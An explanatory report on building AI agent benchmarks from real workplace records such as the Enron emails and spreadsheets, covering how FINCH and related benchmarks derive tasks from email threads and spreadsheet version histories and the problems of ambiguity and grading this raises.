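# Building agent benchmarks from real workplace emails, spreadsheets and other business records, and checking their quality

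## What it means to build a benchmark from work records

An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, code or a web browser. Where a chatbot asked about an error in a budget would explain what to look for, an agent opens the workbook, finds the faulty formula, corrects it and saves the file. A model only produces text, so it needs software, called a harness, to turn that text into actions. The harness opens files and runs code as the model's text directs, passes the results back, stores notes between steps and sets limits on time and cost. A test of an agent therefore evaluates the model and harness together, since the same model can behave differently with a different set of tools, as Banerjee, Lan and Cao (2026) point out in *CRM-Agent-Bench*.

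An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, graded in a common way, that researchers use to compare agents. A typical item in an office benchmark has an instruction for the agent, the input files it starts from, a reference output and a grading rule. The reference output is the file or text that the benchmark's makers accept as correct. The grading rule sets how a grader compares it with the deliverable, which is the file or text the agent hands in.

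*FINCH* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finance and accounting benchmark with items of this form. The benchmark, also called FinWorkBench, first appeared in December 2025, and much of it comes from the emails and spreadsheets of Enron, a US energy company that collapsed in 2001. In one kind of item, an employee had asked a colleague by email to correct a ranking, and both the old and the corrected workbook were attached. The request becomes the instruction, the old workbook the input, and the corrected one the reference output. A human grader opens all the files side by side and passes the agent only if it did what the instruction asked, with no critical errors, omissions or unintended changes. The agent's output need not match the reference cell for cell, since another layout or an equivalent formula may be just as good.

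### Derived, authored and simulated tasks

A work record is a file or message that somebody produced during real work. A task is derived from a work record when the record shows a job that somebody did or asked for and supplies at least one of the files, either the starting material or the finished result. The benchmark's makers have to reconstruct the rest of the task.

An expert who writes a task from scratch starts with the question, then prepares suitable files and solves the problem. This gives a clear question with a known answer, and it can cover work that leaves no files behind. But the expert also has to invent the difficulties, and real files contain many that nobody would think to invent. *Enron's Spreadsheets and Related Emails* (Hermans and Murphy-Hill, 2014) found that 24% of the Enron spreadsheets with formulas contained at least one Excel error value, such as the one for division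 by zero. One file had 83,273 error values.

A third approach is to simulate a company, or part of one, with invented customers, databases and rules. A recent example is CRM-Agent-Bench, from the software company Salesforce, which has 555 tasks in customer relationship management (CRM), such as handling orders, refunds and support requests. Its makers developed many of the workflows with practitioners and adapted others from a public collection of agent recipes, so the procedures are partly based on real practice. But every record and transaction is synthetic, and an AI model plays the customer.

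Simulation makes grading easier because the makers know the complete state of their invented world before and after each attempt, so a program can check all of it. In one case that Banerjee and colleagues describe, an agent replied properly to the customer and made the required calls in the right order, but it put a $15.50 purchase through twice. The only trace was a loyalty balance of 310 points instead of 155, which an automatic check caught. Nobody has such a complete picture of a real company's files. However, a synthetic database is only as messy as its makers chose to make it.

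*Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is harder to classify. It used an internal questionnaire to collect descriptions of real jobs, including expected inputs and desired outputs, and condensed them into 154 scenarios. AI agents then laid out the folders, a crawler filled them with public documents, and AI models wrote matching emails and meeting notes. Human annotators wrote 388 tasks and their reference outputs. Under the definition above, these tasks are simulated, because the questionnaire answers are recollections of work rather than records produced while doing it, and the files were not part of the jobs that staff described. The questionnaire does provide a realistic list of things to ask for.

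| Part of the item | FINCH (email with both files attached) | Workspace-Bench | CRM-Agent-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job | A request in a company email | Staff answers to a questionnaire | Workflows from practitioners and public recipes |
| Starting material | The attached file | Public documents and AI-written files | A synthetic database |
| Standard of correctness | The finished file from the same thread, after checking | An annotator's own output and a list of criteria | Checks on actions, replies and the final database |

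A benchmark derived from real records is not necessarily the better test. FINCH's files are more authentic than Workspace-Bench's, but Workspace-Bench does far more to test whether an agent can find the right file, which is also part of office work. Its largest workspace holds 11,020 files, and the agent has to find the relevant ones among obsolete drafts and badly named folders. A FINCH workflow, the benchmark's name for one item, involves at most 14 files.

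### The Enron archive

Tasks can only be built from records that outsiders are allowed to see, and for company email those have mostly been Enron's. Enron, a Houston energy-trading company, filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Two months later the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the US regulator for interstate electricity and gas, ordered its staff to investigate whether anyone had manipulated energy prices in the western states during 2000 and 2001. At least 200 companies and other bodies handed over information, and most asked for it to be kept confidential.

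FERC published the files anyway, on 26 March 2003. Its *Order Directing the Release of Information* (2003) acknowledged that some of the material might be commercially sensitive, but held that the public's interest in seeing the evidence behind the agency's decisions amounted to "an extraordinary set of circumstances" and outweighed that concern. Within two days of the release, Enron had filed the first of several motions to take parts of the files down, and employees were phoning the agency's hotline. In an April notice, FERC (2003) acknowledged that the release included social security numbers, and it temporarily withdrew the emails. Its staff then reviewed 124,697 documents that companies or individuals wanted removed. By the time of its *Third Order on Re-Release of Data Removed from Public Accessibility* (2004), FERC had decided to withhold 29,085 of them permanently, a little under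 a quarter, and restore the rest.

Several versions of the archive, of quite different sizes, have circulated since. Klimt and Yang (2004), in *Introducing the Enron Corpus*, counted 619,446 raw messages from 158 users. The copy that Carnegie Mellon University distributes has about half a million messages from about 150 users, mostly senior managers, according to the Library of Congress' *Enron email dataset* (2015). It contains no attachments, which matters little to a linguist but rules it out as the only source for a spreadsheet benchmark. Tsipenyuk and Crowcroft (2017), in *An Email Attachment is Worth a Thousand Words, or Is It?*, worked with a fuller version and found that only about 24% of messages in the average mailbox have an attachment, but attachments take up 91% of the space.

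The distributor has withdrawn two versions of the Enron emails with attachments because of the personal data in them, according to EnronData's *EDRM Enron Email Dataset*, though SheetJS's *Enron Spreadsheet Corpus* notes that a 74-gigabyte copy survives on the Internet Archive. Hermans and Murphy-Hill used a version from which cleaners had removed more than 10,000 emails containing such things as credit card numbers and medical details. It still had 752,605 message files and 265,586 attachments. Of these attachments, 51,572 were Excel files, but only 16,189 of those were distinct, and the researchers could open and analyze 15,770. This count is consistent with the "about 15,000" Enron spreadsheets that FINCH gives as its main source.

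The emails around the spreadsheets matter as much as the spreadsheets. Enron staff sent each other about 100 messages with a spreadsheet every day. They had no proper system for tracking versions, so they mailed a new copy whenever something changed, and people could easily end up working from an old one. Hermans and Murphy-Hill identified 68,979 emails that carried or mentioned a spreadsheet, and 20.4% of them contained words like "update", "revised" or "new version". This habit is very useful to benchmark makers because the archive often preserves a file before and after a change, and sometimes a colleague's note about what the change was for.

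### The EUSES corpus

The other public source, the EUSES corpus, is older as a research tool and has much less context. Researchers published it in 2005 for testing methods of finding spreadsheet errors. All but 97 of its 4,498 spreadsheets came from the public web, mainly through search engines, and most of those 97 came from textbook examples. Researchers had to request a copy by email. A workbook found through a search engine comes without the conversation around it, so you usually can't tell who made it, for whom, or what they did with it next.

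FINCH draws on about 450 finance files from EUSES. *Enron versus EUSES* (2015) compared the Enron and EUSES spreadsheets on a dozen measures and found mostly negligible differences. The median spreadsheet has 701 non-empty cells in Enron and 573.5 in EUSES. Hermans and Murphy-Hill had reported a much larger gap between the averages, 6,191 cells per file at Enron against 1,846 in EUSES. Both results can be true because Enron had some enormous workbooks, which raise the average but hardly affect the median.

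### Why there is no second Enron

Companies have good reasons to keep such files private. Spreadsheets can contain pricing models that competitors or customers would want to see, and Hermans and Murphy-Hill say firms fear the embarrassment of outsiders finding their mistakes. Companies that let researchers see their files seldom allow them to publish those files. Employees also never agreed to have their records made public, as FERC learned within days of releasing Enron's. Those records became public because the regulator overrode all these objections during a market scandal, which Hemminger (2005), in *The U.S. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission's 2002 Investigation of Enron*, calls unusual.

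More recently, AI developers have started buying company records. *MIT Technology Review Reports Rise of Startup Data Sales to AI Labs* (2026) summarizes the magazine's reporting on firms that sell them the emails, chats and code of failed startups. In August 2026 Google bid $10 million for the internal data of the bankrupt Spirit Airlines, beating the AI data company Mercor. The data included 500 million chat messages and 100 million emails, some two hundred times as many emails as in the Carnegie Mellon copy of Enron. The flight attendants' union objected on privacy grounds. On 20 August, Huxiu's *Spirit Airlines破产后内部数据被Google千万美元收购用于AI训练* (2026) reported that the sale still needed a judge's approval and that an outside firm was due to remove names and email addresses first. Some buyers use such archives to build practice environments for training agents privately. Companies that have paid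 for these records have little reason to give them away, so public benchmarks will probably keep relying on emails from 2000 and 2001 for some time.

### What FINCH contains

FINCH has 172 workflows, which contain 384 tasks in total. Most workflows combine several linked tasks, such as importing figures, calculating something from them and drawing a chart, but 37 consist of a single task. *FINCH* (2025), the preprint, also sorts the workflows by type, and some fall under more than one: 119 involve calculation, 86 restructuring or formatting, 44 data entry, and 3 translation. Experts spent over 700 hours on annotation, or about four hours per workflow.

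To create the workflows, the makers looked for requests in email threads, compared successive versions of the same workbook, and worked backwards from finished spreadsheets and reports, including documents from investment firms, the World Bank and the Canadian and British governments. The link to real work is stronger for some workflows than for others. A request found in an email is one that somebody actually made, but when the starting point is a finished report, an expert has to write the request that might have led to it. Another 13 workflows are adapted from items in two existing benchmarks, WideSearch and DABStep, and so are not derived from work records in the sense used here.

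FINCH's "1,710 spreadsheets" are individual sheets, the tabs within a workbook. Many occur more than once, and the 956 distinct sheets sit in 301 Excel files. Together the sheets hold 27 million cells. The average workflow has 157,000 cells but the median has 15,000, and the largest has 3.7 million, about a seventh of the whole benchmark. Formulas are even more unevenly spread, with an average of 21,500 per workflow and a median of 212. An agent that fails on the few giant workbooks may therefore still cope with most of FINCH. Even the median workflow is large compared with the median Enron file, which has 701 non-empty cells, although the comparison is rough because a workflow usually includes several files.

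How useful a score on such a benchmark is depends on whether the tasks still represent real work after the makers have selected and edited them, and whether experts agree on what a correct deliverable looks like. It also depends on how often an AI model gets the grade wrong when it replaces a human grader, and whether the same agent would get the same score on another attempt, or with a different harness or time limit.

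## Deriving tasks from email threads

An email thread with both the old and the corrected file attached can provide a task's starting file and a reference answer. The emails may not explain the task fully, though, because Enron staff were writing to colleagues who already knew the background. Benchmark makers have to work out what the recipient knew and decide how much of it to tell the agent.

### From email to instruction

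The Enron archive is far too large for experts to read, so Dong and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5 search it. They prompted the model to find messages that explicitly state a business goal, such as "update the RAC rankings" or "revise the 2002 allocations", and that refer to at least one attached spreadsheet. For each thread it selected, GPT-5 summarized what the writer wanted and drafted a description of the workflow.

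This search already favors clear requests. A manager who wrote "see attached, you know what to do" was delegating real work but didn't state a goal, so the email fails the first condition. The search will also miss some suitable threads, and the only way to estimate how many is to read a sample of the rejected emails.

Experts then turn the email and the model's draft into an instruction. They replace the conversational wording and drop details specific to the people or the occasion, but keep the business purpose. They also delete personal contact details and signatures that the task doesn't need. The result reads more like a specification than a typical message to a colleague. One FINCH instruction, which may not come from an email, requires two charts on each of three worksheets and gives the chart types, axes, data series and period.

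The last step is to check the attached files against the instruction and repair them where necessary. How much work this takes depends on which files the thread contains.

### Strongly and partially grounded threads

FINCH calls a thread strongly grounded if both the input file and the finished file are attached to its messages. A thread is partially grounded if the email states a clear goal but some of the files are missing. In the preprint, these can be any of the files, so a thread with only an intermediate report qualifies. In the version published in July 2026, Dong and colleagues narrow the definition to threads with either the inputs or the reference outputs, but not both.

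With a strongly grounded thread, annotators mainly compare the two attachments and confirm that the second contains the requested change and no others. With a partially grounded thread, they look for the missing file among other versions of the same workbook and edit what they find until it fits the request. If no version is suitable, they create the file themselves, which usually takes much longer.

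If an email thread has only the starting workbook, an annotator may have to do the job, in which case the reference output is a modern expert's answer instead of the Enron employee's. If the thread has only the finished workbook, the answer is authentic, but the annotator may have to make a starting file by undoing the work. That file will contain only the faults the annotator thought to put back, so it is probably tidier than the one the employee received.

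Dong and colleagues describe strongly grounded threads as "relatively rare", but they give no figure and don't say how many of the 172 workflows came from emails. They don't explain the rarity either, but a likely reason is that a thread has to meet four conditions. The person asking has to attach the old file, and the colleague has to send the new one back in the same thread, rather than save it to a shared drive or hand over a printout. Both messages have to survive in one of the roughly 150 mailboxes, and both files still have to open. The true rates are unknown, but if each condition held for half of all requests, independently of the others, only one request in sixteen would meet all four.

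### What Enron staff wrote down

Hermans and Murphy-Hill studied how Enron staff discussed spreadsheets. After leaving out contact entries and drafts, they had 717,102 emails. Of these, 44,214 had a spreadsheet attached, and another 24,765 had none but contained a word such as "spreadsheet", "worksheet" or "model". This second group made up more than a third of the emails they classed as spreadsheet-related.

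Some of those emails refer to a workbook the recipient was expected to recognize, such as "the spreadsheet which is utilized in the UK". Hermans and Murphy-Hill note that such vague references can lead to mistakes. Other writers asked a colleague to send the spreadsheets behind some graphs, or mentioned a directory where the traders kept their models. Even when a file was attached, the email was often an announcement rather than a request. A benchmark maker who finds "I have attached the most recent update of the tank spreadsheet" has the finished file, but not the previous version or the reason for the update.

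In other cases the email explains something that may not be clear from the workbook. One writer worked through an example of a rule for pollution allowances carried over from earlier years. Of 25 allowances, 40% (10) counted at full value and the other 60% (15) at half value, for a total of 17.5. The 50% was a setting on the workbook's "Inputs" sheet, but a reader could find it there without learning what it applied to. Without the email, an agent would have to work the rule out from the formulas.

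These figures are rough because they rely on keyword matches. The word "model" appears in emails unrelated to Excel, and one match was a job advertisement asking for spreadsheet skills. An email about "the numbers you sent" would not count unless it had a spreadsheet attached. Hermans and Murphy-Hill also found error-related words, such as "mistake" or "incorrect", in 4,140 of the spreadsheet emails (6.0%), but the writers did not necessarily ask anyone to fix anything.

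No one can tell from the archive how much of a typical request people put in writing, because the spoken part was not recorded. The quoted emails do suggest that staff wrote down information they thought the recipient lacked and left out what both already knew. If so, the requests that look least complete to an outsider may often come from people who worked closely together.

### An invented thread, step by step

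Suppose that Karen, a sales manager, writes to Tom, an analyst: "The Q3 customer ranking has Delta in twice, so the order is wrong. Can you fix it before Thursday, and do the usual with the small ones?" She attaches the workbook. Tom isn't sure what to do with the small customers this time, so he calls her and they settle it. He replies "Here it is, as discussed" and attaches a corrected file. He has also updated an exchange rate on another sheet from 1.48 to 1.52, which Karen didn't ask for.

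The ranking sheet changes as follows, with revenue in millions of dollars:

| Row | Karen's file | Tom's file |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder, 9.0 | Alder, 9.0 |
| 2 | Birch, 5.2 | Delta, 6.4 |
| 3 | Delta, 4.1 | Birch, 5.2 |
| 4 | Cedar, 3.0 | Cedar, 3.0 |
| 5 | Delta, 2.3 | Other, 1.4 (unranked) |
| 6 | Elm, 0.8 | |
| 7 | Fir, 0.6 | |

Karen's message meets both search conditions, since it states a goal and refers to an attached spreadsheet. GPT-5 might describe the workflow as "correct the third-quarter ranking by resolving a duplicate entry and treating small customers in the usual way". Both workbooks are in the thread, so the workflow is strongly grounded.

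An annotator who compares the files can recover most of what Tom did. He added the two Delta figures, which moved Delta above Birch, and combined Elm and Fir into one row. The annotator might then write this instruction: "Combine the two Delta rows by adding their revenue. Group customers with revenue under $1 million into an unranked row called Other. Sort the remaining customers by revenue and renumber them. Leave the other sheets unchanged." The instruction leaves out the names, the Thursday deadline and "as discussed".

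The annotator also has to change the exchange rate in Tom's file back to 1.48. Otherwise, the output of an agent that correctly left the other sheet alone would differ from the reference output, and a careless grader might mark it down. Restoring the rate is harmless if nothing in the ranking depends on it. If the revenue figures were converted with the new rate, the annotator would have to recalculate them, which changes what Tom sent, or add the new rate to the instruction, which changes what Karen asked for.

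The rule for small customers can't be recovered. Tom's file fits a limit of $1 million or any other limit above $0.8 million and up to $3 million. Karen may instead have asked for the top four customers only, or had a reason to group Elm and Fir in particular. All these rules produce the same ranking, so the annotator has to pick one and write it into the instruction as fact, though Karen and Tom may never have used it. The thread also doesn't show whether Karen accepted the result or phoned again with another correction.

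### What a clear instruction leaves out

The main objection to this procedure is that it removes the ambiguity that made the work hard. The hard part for Tom was knowing what "the usual" meant and realizing that he should ask. Merging two rows and sorting a list is easy by comparison. An agent that passes the rewritten task has shown only that it can carry out a specification someone else wrote.

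Tasks designed by experts may lack some of the conditions under which people really delegate work, according to the survey *Work Agents* (2026). A rewritten email task has the same weakness because, although the workbook is real, an expert has reworded the request. The survey's example of spreadsheet tasks drawn from real requests is SpreadsheetBench, which takes them from online user forums. People who post there write for strangers, so they have more reason to explain themselves than Karen did.

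The usual reply is that a request can't be used to measure performance if the answers can't be graded. If agents received Karen's email as she wrote it, one might group every customer below $1 million, another might delete the small customers, and a third might leave them in place and add a note. All three readings are reasonable, and a grader who passed only the answer that matched Tom's file would be rewarding agents for correctly guessing what was said on a telephone call.

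That reply is convincing when the missing decision is lost, but surviving files can resolve some ambiguity. If the archive also held the second-quarter ranking, and that ranking grouped customers under $1 million as "Other", an agent could work out what "the usual" meant. Looking this up is part of an analyst's job, and a benchmark could fairly test it. The annotator could leave Karen's phrase in the instruction and supply the earlier ranking, and spell out the rule only if no such file had survived.

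FINCH does keep some ambiguity of this kind inside its workbooks. In one pricing sheet, a column heading suggests a measure of daily exposure, but the column's formula shows that it deals with payments on a 55-day schedule. Dong and colleagues looked for the first clear error in each workflow that Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed. They attributed 10% of the failures to misunderstanding the task, often because the model had overlooked context in the files. That share might well be higher if agents had to work from the original emails.

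One way to find out would be to run the same workflows with both versions of the request. *Lost in the Request* (2026) uses a related design to study questions about Enron emails. It compares 100 simple questions with three other groups of 100 that each add one complication. In one group, the agent needs earlier messages in the thread to answer. A comparison using FINCH could go further by keeping the task constant and varying only the wording and the available messages. It would have to leave out requests whose meaning depended on a lost conversation. Outsiders can't easily run this comparison, because the December 2025 dataset card from Dong and colleagues lists fields for the instruction, input files, reference outputs and type labels, but none for the source thread.

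A benchmark that did supply the thread would have to cut it off at the request, since Tom's reply contains the answer. *OfficeTown* (2026), a benchmark of 406 tasks, gives its agents the materials that were available to the person responsible when the work was assigned, including shared files that this person was allowed to see, and nothing from later solutions. This rule would suit the ranking task, where it would mean supplying Tom's mailbox up to the moment Karen wrote to him. Applying the cutoff to the whole mailbox would be safer than applying it to the thread alone, because people forward finished files and later workbooks often contain earlier corrections. However, a mailbox exposes far more personal information than a pair of spreadsheets, and somebody has to check all of it.

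Benchmark makers could also let the agent ask questions. A person or another AI model would have to play Karen and answer from a script. The script would be invented, like the customers in CRM-Agent-Bench, but the grader could at least check whether the agent noticed that it needed to ask.

### EmailBench: usage counts and invented emails

Another approach is to count what people ask for and then write new requests on the same topics. *EmailBench* (Singh, Uniyal and colleagues, 2026) did this at Microsoft, using aggregate counts of what users wanted from a prototype AI agent for Outlook, the company's email program. The most common requests were to search and summarize messages, followed by scheduling meetings and forwarding or replying to threads. The researchers used the counts to help choose topics for 206 scenarios and created a mailbox of 65 invented messages to go with them. The invented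 mailbox is for Vince Kaminski, a real Enron executive, and it borrows themes and working relationships from the Enron archive but copies none of the emails.

The advantage of the counts over Enron's emails is that they show what people recently wanted from an AI agent, while Enron's staff were asking one another for help in 2000 and 2001. But they don't include the wording of requests, attachments or finished work. They also had limited influence on the final mix of tasks. The first 40 scenarios covered multi-step jobs that the prototype had failed. The next 50 filled gaps in areas such as calendars and contacts, 32 more involved several named users, and the last 84 brought every category up to at least eight scenarios. Singh and colleagues therefore say the counts don't establish that the mix matches real use.

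EmailBench's requests are also explicit. One asks for the percentage of each sender's emails that are unread, listing only senders above 50%, from highest to lowest. This is as precise as the rewritten version of Karen's request. The agent gets a single request and can't ask for clarification. The two benchmarks are similar in this respect, although the agent in FINCH still has the difficulty of working with real workbooks.

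Inventing both the request and the mailbox did not ensure that they matched, either. Every test used Kaminski's mailbox, even though 30 scenarios specified a different user. Some other scenarios called for tools that the agents lacked. In the unread-mail scenario, a faulty text check could reject an answer with the correct percentages.

Singh and colleagues ran eight model configurations once each in May 2026. The best, labeled Claude Sonnet 4.5, passed 33.5% of the scenarios, although 99.7% of its tool calls ran without an observed failure. When the researchers set aside 54 scenarios with the wrong user or missing tools, its pass rate fell to 28.3%, because it had passed 48.1% of the ones they removed. Some of those tasks may have been possible even in the wrong person's mailbox. Lenient grading may also help explain the higher pass rate on the removed scenarios, since 42.6% of them were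 graded solely by an AI model, compared with 13.2% of the rest.

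## Deriving tasks from spreadsheet version histories

Most changes to a workbook have no written request, but people often keep both the old and new files. Benchmark makers can use the older file as the input and the newer one as the reference output, and write the missing instruction themselves. They first need to know which files are versions of the same workbook and in what order people made them.

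Programmers usually have this information because they use version control, software that stores each version of their code with its author, its date and a short note about the change. Spreadsheet users rarely use version control. Jansen, Hermans and Tazelaar (2018), in *Detecting and Predicting Evolution in Spreadsheets*, explain that it suits text files and generally handles workbooks poorly. Researchers have had to reconstruct the histories of Enron's spreadsheets from the copies that staff emailed one another.

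### Finding versions by file name

In *VEnron* (2016), Dou, Xu and colleagues sorted part of the Enron archive into version families, which are sets of files that appear to be successive versions of one workbook. Spreadsheet researchers call these evolution groups. The archive had 15,879 readable spreadsheets, which make about 126 million possible pairs, far too many to compare by hand, so they started with the file names.

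One family is a monthly report on storage volumes, with file names such as May00_FOM_Req2.xls and Jun00_FOM_Req.xls. A program removed numbers, month names, punctuation and words like "final" from every name, which left "FOMReq" for both files. It then grouped files with the same shortened name, producing 6,205 groups. The researchers checked the 307 groups with more than five files. They looked for similar worksheet names, table layouts and formulas, and read the emails for phrases such as "an update to the original one". After removing files that didn't belong and regrouping others, they had 360 families with 7,294 files. Of these families, 231 exactly matched the program's original groups.

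Dou and colleagues ordered the versions in each family using the dates and wording of the emails, as well as dates in the file names, worksheet names or cells, which 317 of the 360 families had. They placed each family's versions in a single sequence, which can be wrong if two people edited separate copies at the same time. In 260 families, more than one person sent out new versions. Comparing two copies edited in parallel would list changes that nobody made as one piece of work. The archive also contains only the versions that people emailed, so the difference between consecutive versions may combine several rounds of editing.

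### Grouping files by content

In September 2000 the storage report got a new file name, "FOM 0900.xls". The program shortened this to "FOM" and put the file in a different family, although it was the same report. *SpreadCluster* (Xu, Dou and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that avoids this problem by comparing the files' contents.

SpreadCluster compares worksheets by their table headers and names, which tend to stay the same from one version to the next, while the numbers change constantly and formulas can change whenever somebody adds a row. The program treats each worksheet as a list of headers and gives more weight to headers that are common in that worksheet and rare in others. It uses these weights to calculate a similarity between 0 and 1 for any two worksheets. The worksheets match if their similarity is at least 0.60 and their names share a keyword, such as "Storage".

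The similarity of two workbooks, A and B, is the share of all their worksheets that have a match in the other workbook:

similarity(A, B) = matched worksheets in A and B / (worksheets in A + worksheets in B)

If workbook A has four worksheets and workbook B has three, and each of B's worksheets matches a different one in A, then six of the seven worksheets have a match and the similarity is 0.86. The program adds a file to a family if it scores at least 0.33 against any file already there. This lets it group the versions of a workbook that changes a little every month, even when the last version looks nothing like the first. But a chain of partial resemblances can also connect unrelated workbooks.

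To set the two thresholds, the researchers corrected the families in VEnron, tried every combination of thresholds in steps of 0.01, and kept the combination that best reproduced those families. Then they ran SpreadCluster and the older file-name program on all the Enron spreadsheets and inspected every family that either program proposed.

| | File names | SpreadCluster |
|---|---|---|
| Families proposed | 1,613 | 1,561 |
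| Proposed families that were exactly right (precision) | 965 (59.8%) | 1,226 (78.5%) |
| Known families reproduced exactly, out of 1,609 (recall) | 783 (48.7%) | 1,137 (70.7%) |
| Known families missed entirely | 272 | 90 |

This test is strict because a single missing or extra file makes a family count as wrong. Benchmark makers need only two consecutive versions, so they could still use many of the imperfect families.

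The recall figures need more caution because nobody knows how many version families the archive contains. Xu and colleagues pooled the families that either program had found and that had passed inspection, merged the ones that overlapped, and called the result the "ground truth". This pool of 1,609 families and 12,254 files is also their new corpus, VEnron2. A family that both programs missed isn't in the pool, so missing it doesn't lower either program's recall. SpreadCluster therefore found 70.7% of the known families, and probably a smaller share of all families.

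SpreadCluster entirely missed 90 families in the pool and the file-name program missed 272, which leaves 1,247 that both found at least in part. If the two programs' misses were unrelated, both would have missed only about 20 families outside the pool (90 × 272 / 1,247), which would hardly lower the recall. But the misses are probably related, because people who name their files carelessly may also label their tables carelessly, so the true number could be much larger. The comparison between the two programs is more reliable, since any families missed by both would lower both recall figures in the same proportion.

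SpreadCluster also had an advantage in this test, because the researchers had set its thresholds using many of the same files. It still performed well on two other collections with the same thresholds. In FUSE, a large collection of spreadsheets from the web, 182 of the 200 families the researchers sampled were correct, as were 170 of 213 in EUSES.

For a benchmark, false families do more harm than missed ones, because a false family can produce a task whose "later version" is really a different workbook. A few hundred good pairs are enough, so missed families matter mainly because they make the selection less representative. Both programs work best on workbooks with consistent names and labels, which are likely to be easier for an agent too.

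### From two versions to a task

FINCH also started from families of workbooks in the Enron and EUSES collections, though it cites neither VEnron nor SpreadCluster. Most of its families probably came from Enron, since SpreadCluster placed only 481 of 4,140 EUSES files in any family.

An AI model first identified consecutive versions. For each pair or longer chain, GPT-5 described all the changes and proposed one or more types of work that might explain them, such as "data entry, structuring, and visualization". If experts judged that the changes formed a coherent piece of work, they turned the description into a precise instruction and edited the workbooks until they differed by exactly what the instruction asked for. As with the emails, Dong and colleagues don't say how many workflows they made this way.

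Even listing the changes between two versions is difficult, because one edit can alter many formulas. Suppose a cell adds A1 and B1, and somebody inserts a column between them. Excel automatically rewrites the formula to add A1 and C1. If 1,000 rows have the same formula, a simple comparison will report 1,000 changed formulas, although the person made one change and every result is the same. Jansen and colleagues shorten the list by treating copies of a formula as one formula, then matching each formula in the old version with the most similar one in the new version. Other changes are harder to identify. Xu notes in *Understanding Spreadsheet Evolution in Practice* that comparison tools often fail when somebody inserts a single cell and pushes its neighbors down or to the right. A model working from such a comparison could describe an employee's single edit as a hundred separate edits.

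Some differences between versions don't come from anyone's edits. Hermans and Murphy-Hill found the function NOW, which gives the current date and time, in 1,501 Enron spreadsheets. Its value changes whenever Excel recalculates the file, even if the user only wanted to look at the file. Experts have to recognize changes like this and leave them out of the instruction.

Many other differences are just new figures. In VEnron, 346 of the 360 families have changes in typed values and 217 have changes in formulas. In 240 families, people told the versions apart by date, so many pairs are probably last month's report and this month's. An agent can't update a report for July without July's figures, which usually came from outside the workbook. The annotator has to find those figures and supply them, either separately or in the input file, or choose a different pair.

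### One diff, three purposes

Suppose that an archive contains two versions of a small office's budget. Costs are in thousands of dollars:

| Item | Earlier version | Later version | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 12 | 9 | Typed |
| Salaries | 600 | 450 | 50 per person |
| Travel | 48 | 36 | 4 per person |
| Training | 24 | 18 | 2 per person |
| Rent | 90 | 90 | Typed |
| Total | 762 | 594 | Sum of the four costs |

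Five cells have changed, but somebody typed only one of the new values and Excel calculated the other four. A diff, or list of changes, is seldom this clear. It still fits at least three purposes:

- The analyst may have discovered that the office has nine employees and corrected a mistake.
- Head office may have set a limit of $600,000, and nine was the largest number of staff that fit. (With ten, the total would be $650,000.)
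- The manager may have asked what the budget would look like if three people left, and the analyst saved a copy with the answer.

These purposes lead to different instructions with different correct answers. "Correct the number of staff to nine" has only one correct answer, but "Bring the budget below $600,000" has many. For example, an agent could keep ten people and cut all travel and training, for a total of $590,000, and a grader who expected nine staff would be wrong to fail it. "Show what happens if three people leave" requires an alternative alongside the current budget, so an agent that overwrote the original figures would have made a serious mistake, even though its file would look just like the later version.

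The annotator can avoid guessing by describing the change without a reason: "Change the number of staff to nine and keep the existing formulas." FINCH mostly takes this approach, since its instructions are meant to describe the transformation precisely. A wrong guess about the purpose then doesn't affect the grading. But, as with a rewritten email, this may remove the hard decision, so that the agent only has to type a 9. Such tasks are still worth having, because even a fully specified change can be difficult in a workbook with dozens of sheets. They show changes that professionals really made, but they don't quite support the claim by Dong and colleagues that comparing versions reveals the goals behind professionals' work.

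Researchers who study revisions of text have the same problem. *Making Revisions Understandable* (Lan, Zhang and Dragut, 2026) distinguishes an edit action, such as inserting a phrase, from the edit intention, the writer's reason for it. It warns that comparing large units of text can mix several intentions. Comparing whole workbooks can do the same. Some collections of Wikipedia revisions include the editors' own comments, which are good evidence of intention. Enron's emails sometimes provide such evidence too, and the storage report has a "Comments" worksheet that lists changes by date. Usually there is less evidence. Dou and colleagues searched the 8,587 emails connected with VEnron's files for words about spreadsheets, errors or modifications, and found none in 77.3% of them.

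### Building the history instead

*Back to the Future* (Uniyal, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deriving tasks from finished workbooks without their real version histories. The workbooks come from the Enron and FUSE collections. A program removes formulas, charts, pivot tables (which summarize data by category) and rules that format cells according to their values. It then works out the orders in which a person could have added them. For instance, a chart of a calculated column can't come before the column. Each step or series of steps in one of these possible histories can become a task. The full set has 2,977 tasks, from which the researchers chose 150 for their benchmark.

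For each task, an AI model writes three instructions in varying detail. In one example, the input has people's ages, heights and weights. The longest instruction gives the formula for body mass index (BMI), the cells to fill and the layout of a chart. The shortest just asks for a scatter chart of age and BMI, so the agent has to work out that BMI must be calculated first. Agents scored lower when the instructions were shorter. Some may have failed to work out what the instructions left out. Because an automatic grader compares each result with the original workbook, others may have lost points for making a reasonable chart that differed from the original.

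Uniyal and colleagues present these histories only as possible ones, so they don't have to guess what an Enron employee intended, but it's possible that nobody ever did the work in those steps. *OfficeEditBench* relies more heavily on invention. According to *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), the benchmark's hardest tasks combine public business and government data with invented staff, approvals and version chains. As in other simulated tasks, the makers know the purpose of every change, but these chains aren't evidence of how people revise files at work.

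### Asking the people who made the changes

Jansen and colleagues wanted to know why people change spreadsheets. They didn't use VEnron because they couldn't question the people who made its spreadsheets. Instead, they got two version families, with 73 files in total, from Alliander, a Dutch energy network company. Each family covered about three years. The creators put the files in order, and the researchers compared the formulas in consecutive versions, then interviewed the creators about the findings.

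One of the workbooks analyzed failures in the electricity grid. In November 2016 it shrank from almost a million filled cells to 529,853, mostly because the workbook had become very slow and its creator filtered out rows that the calculations didn't need. The creator also deleted one year of data. The researchers had assumed that the reduction came from removing old data. An annotator with only the two files could easily have made the same assumption and written an instruction to delete old records.

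The creators said they had changed formulas mostly to give readers the extra information they wanted or to make the workbook easier to maintain. The researchers also found corrections of earlier errors, which neither creator had mentioned. Even an interview may therefore miss some reasons, especially when the changes are up to three years old.

The study also suggests that a long version history may contain little variety. The other workbook, a report on failures in the gas network, had 617 formula changes over 35 versions, but they affected only 62 distinct formulas. About half of these changed between 13 and 20 times, mainly because the creator had to adjust them for each new month's data. A benchmark maker who took a task from every pair of versions would get nearly the same task many times. FINCH's annotators were told to skip workflows that resembled existing ones.

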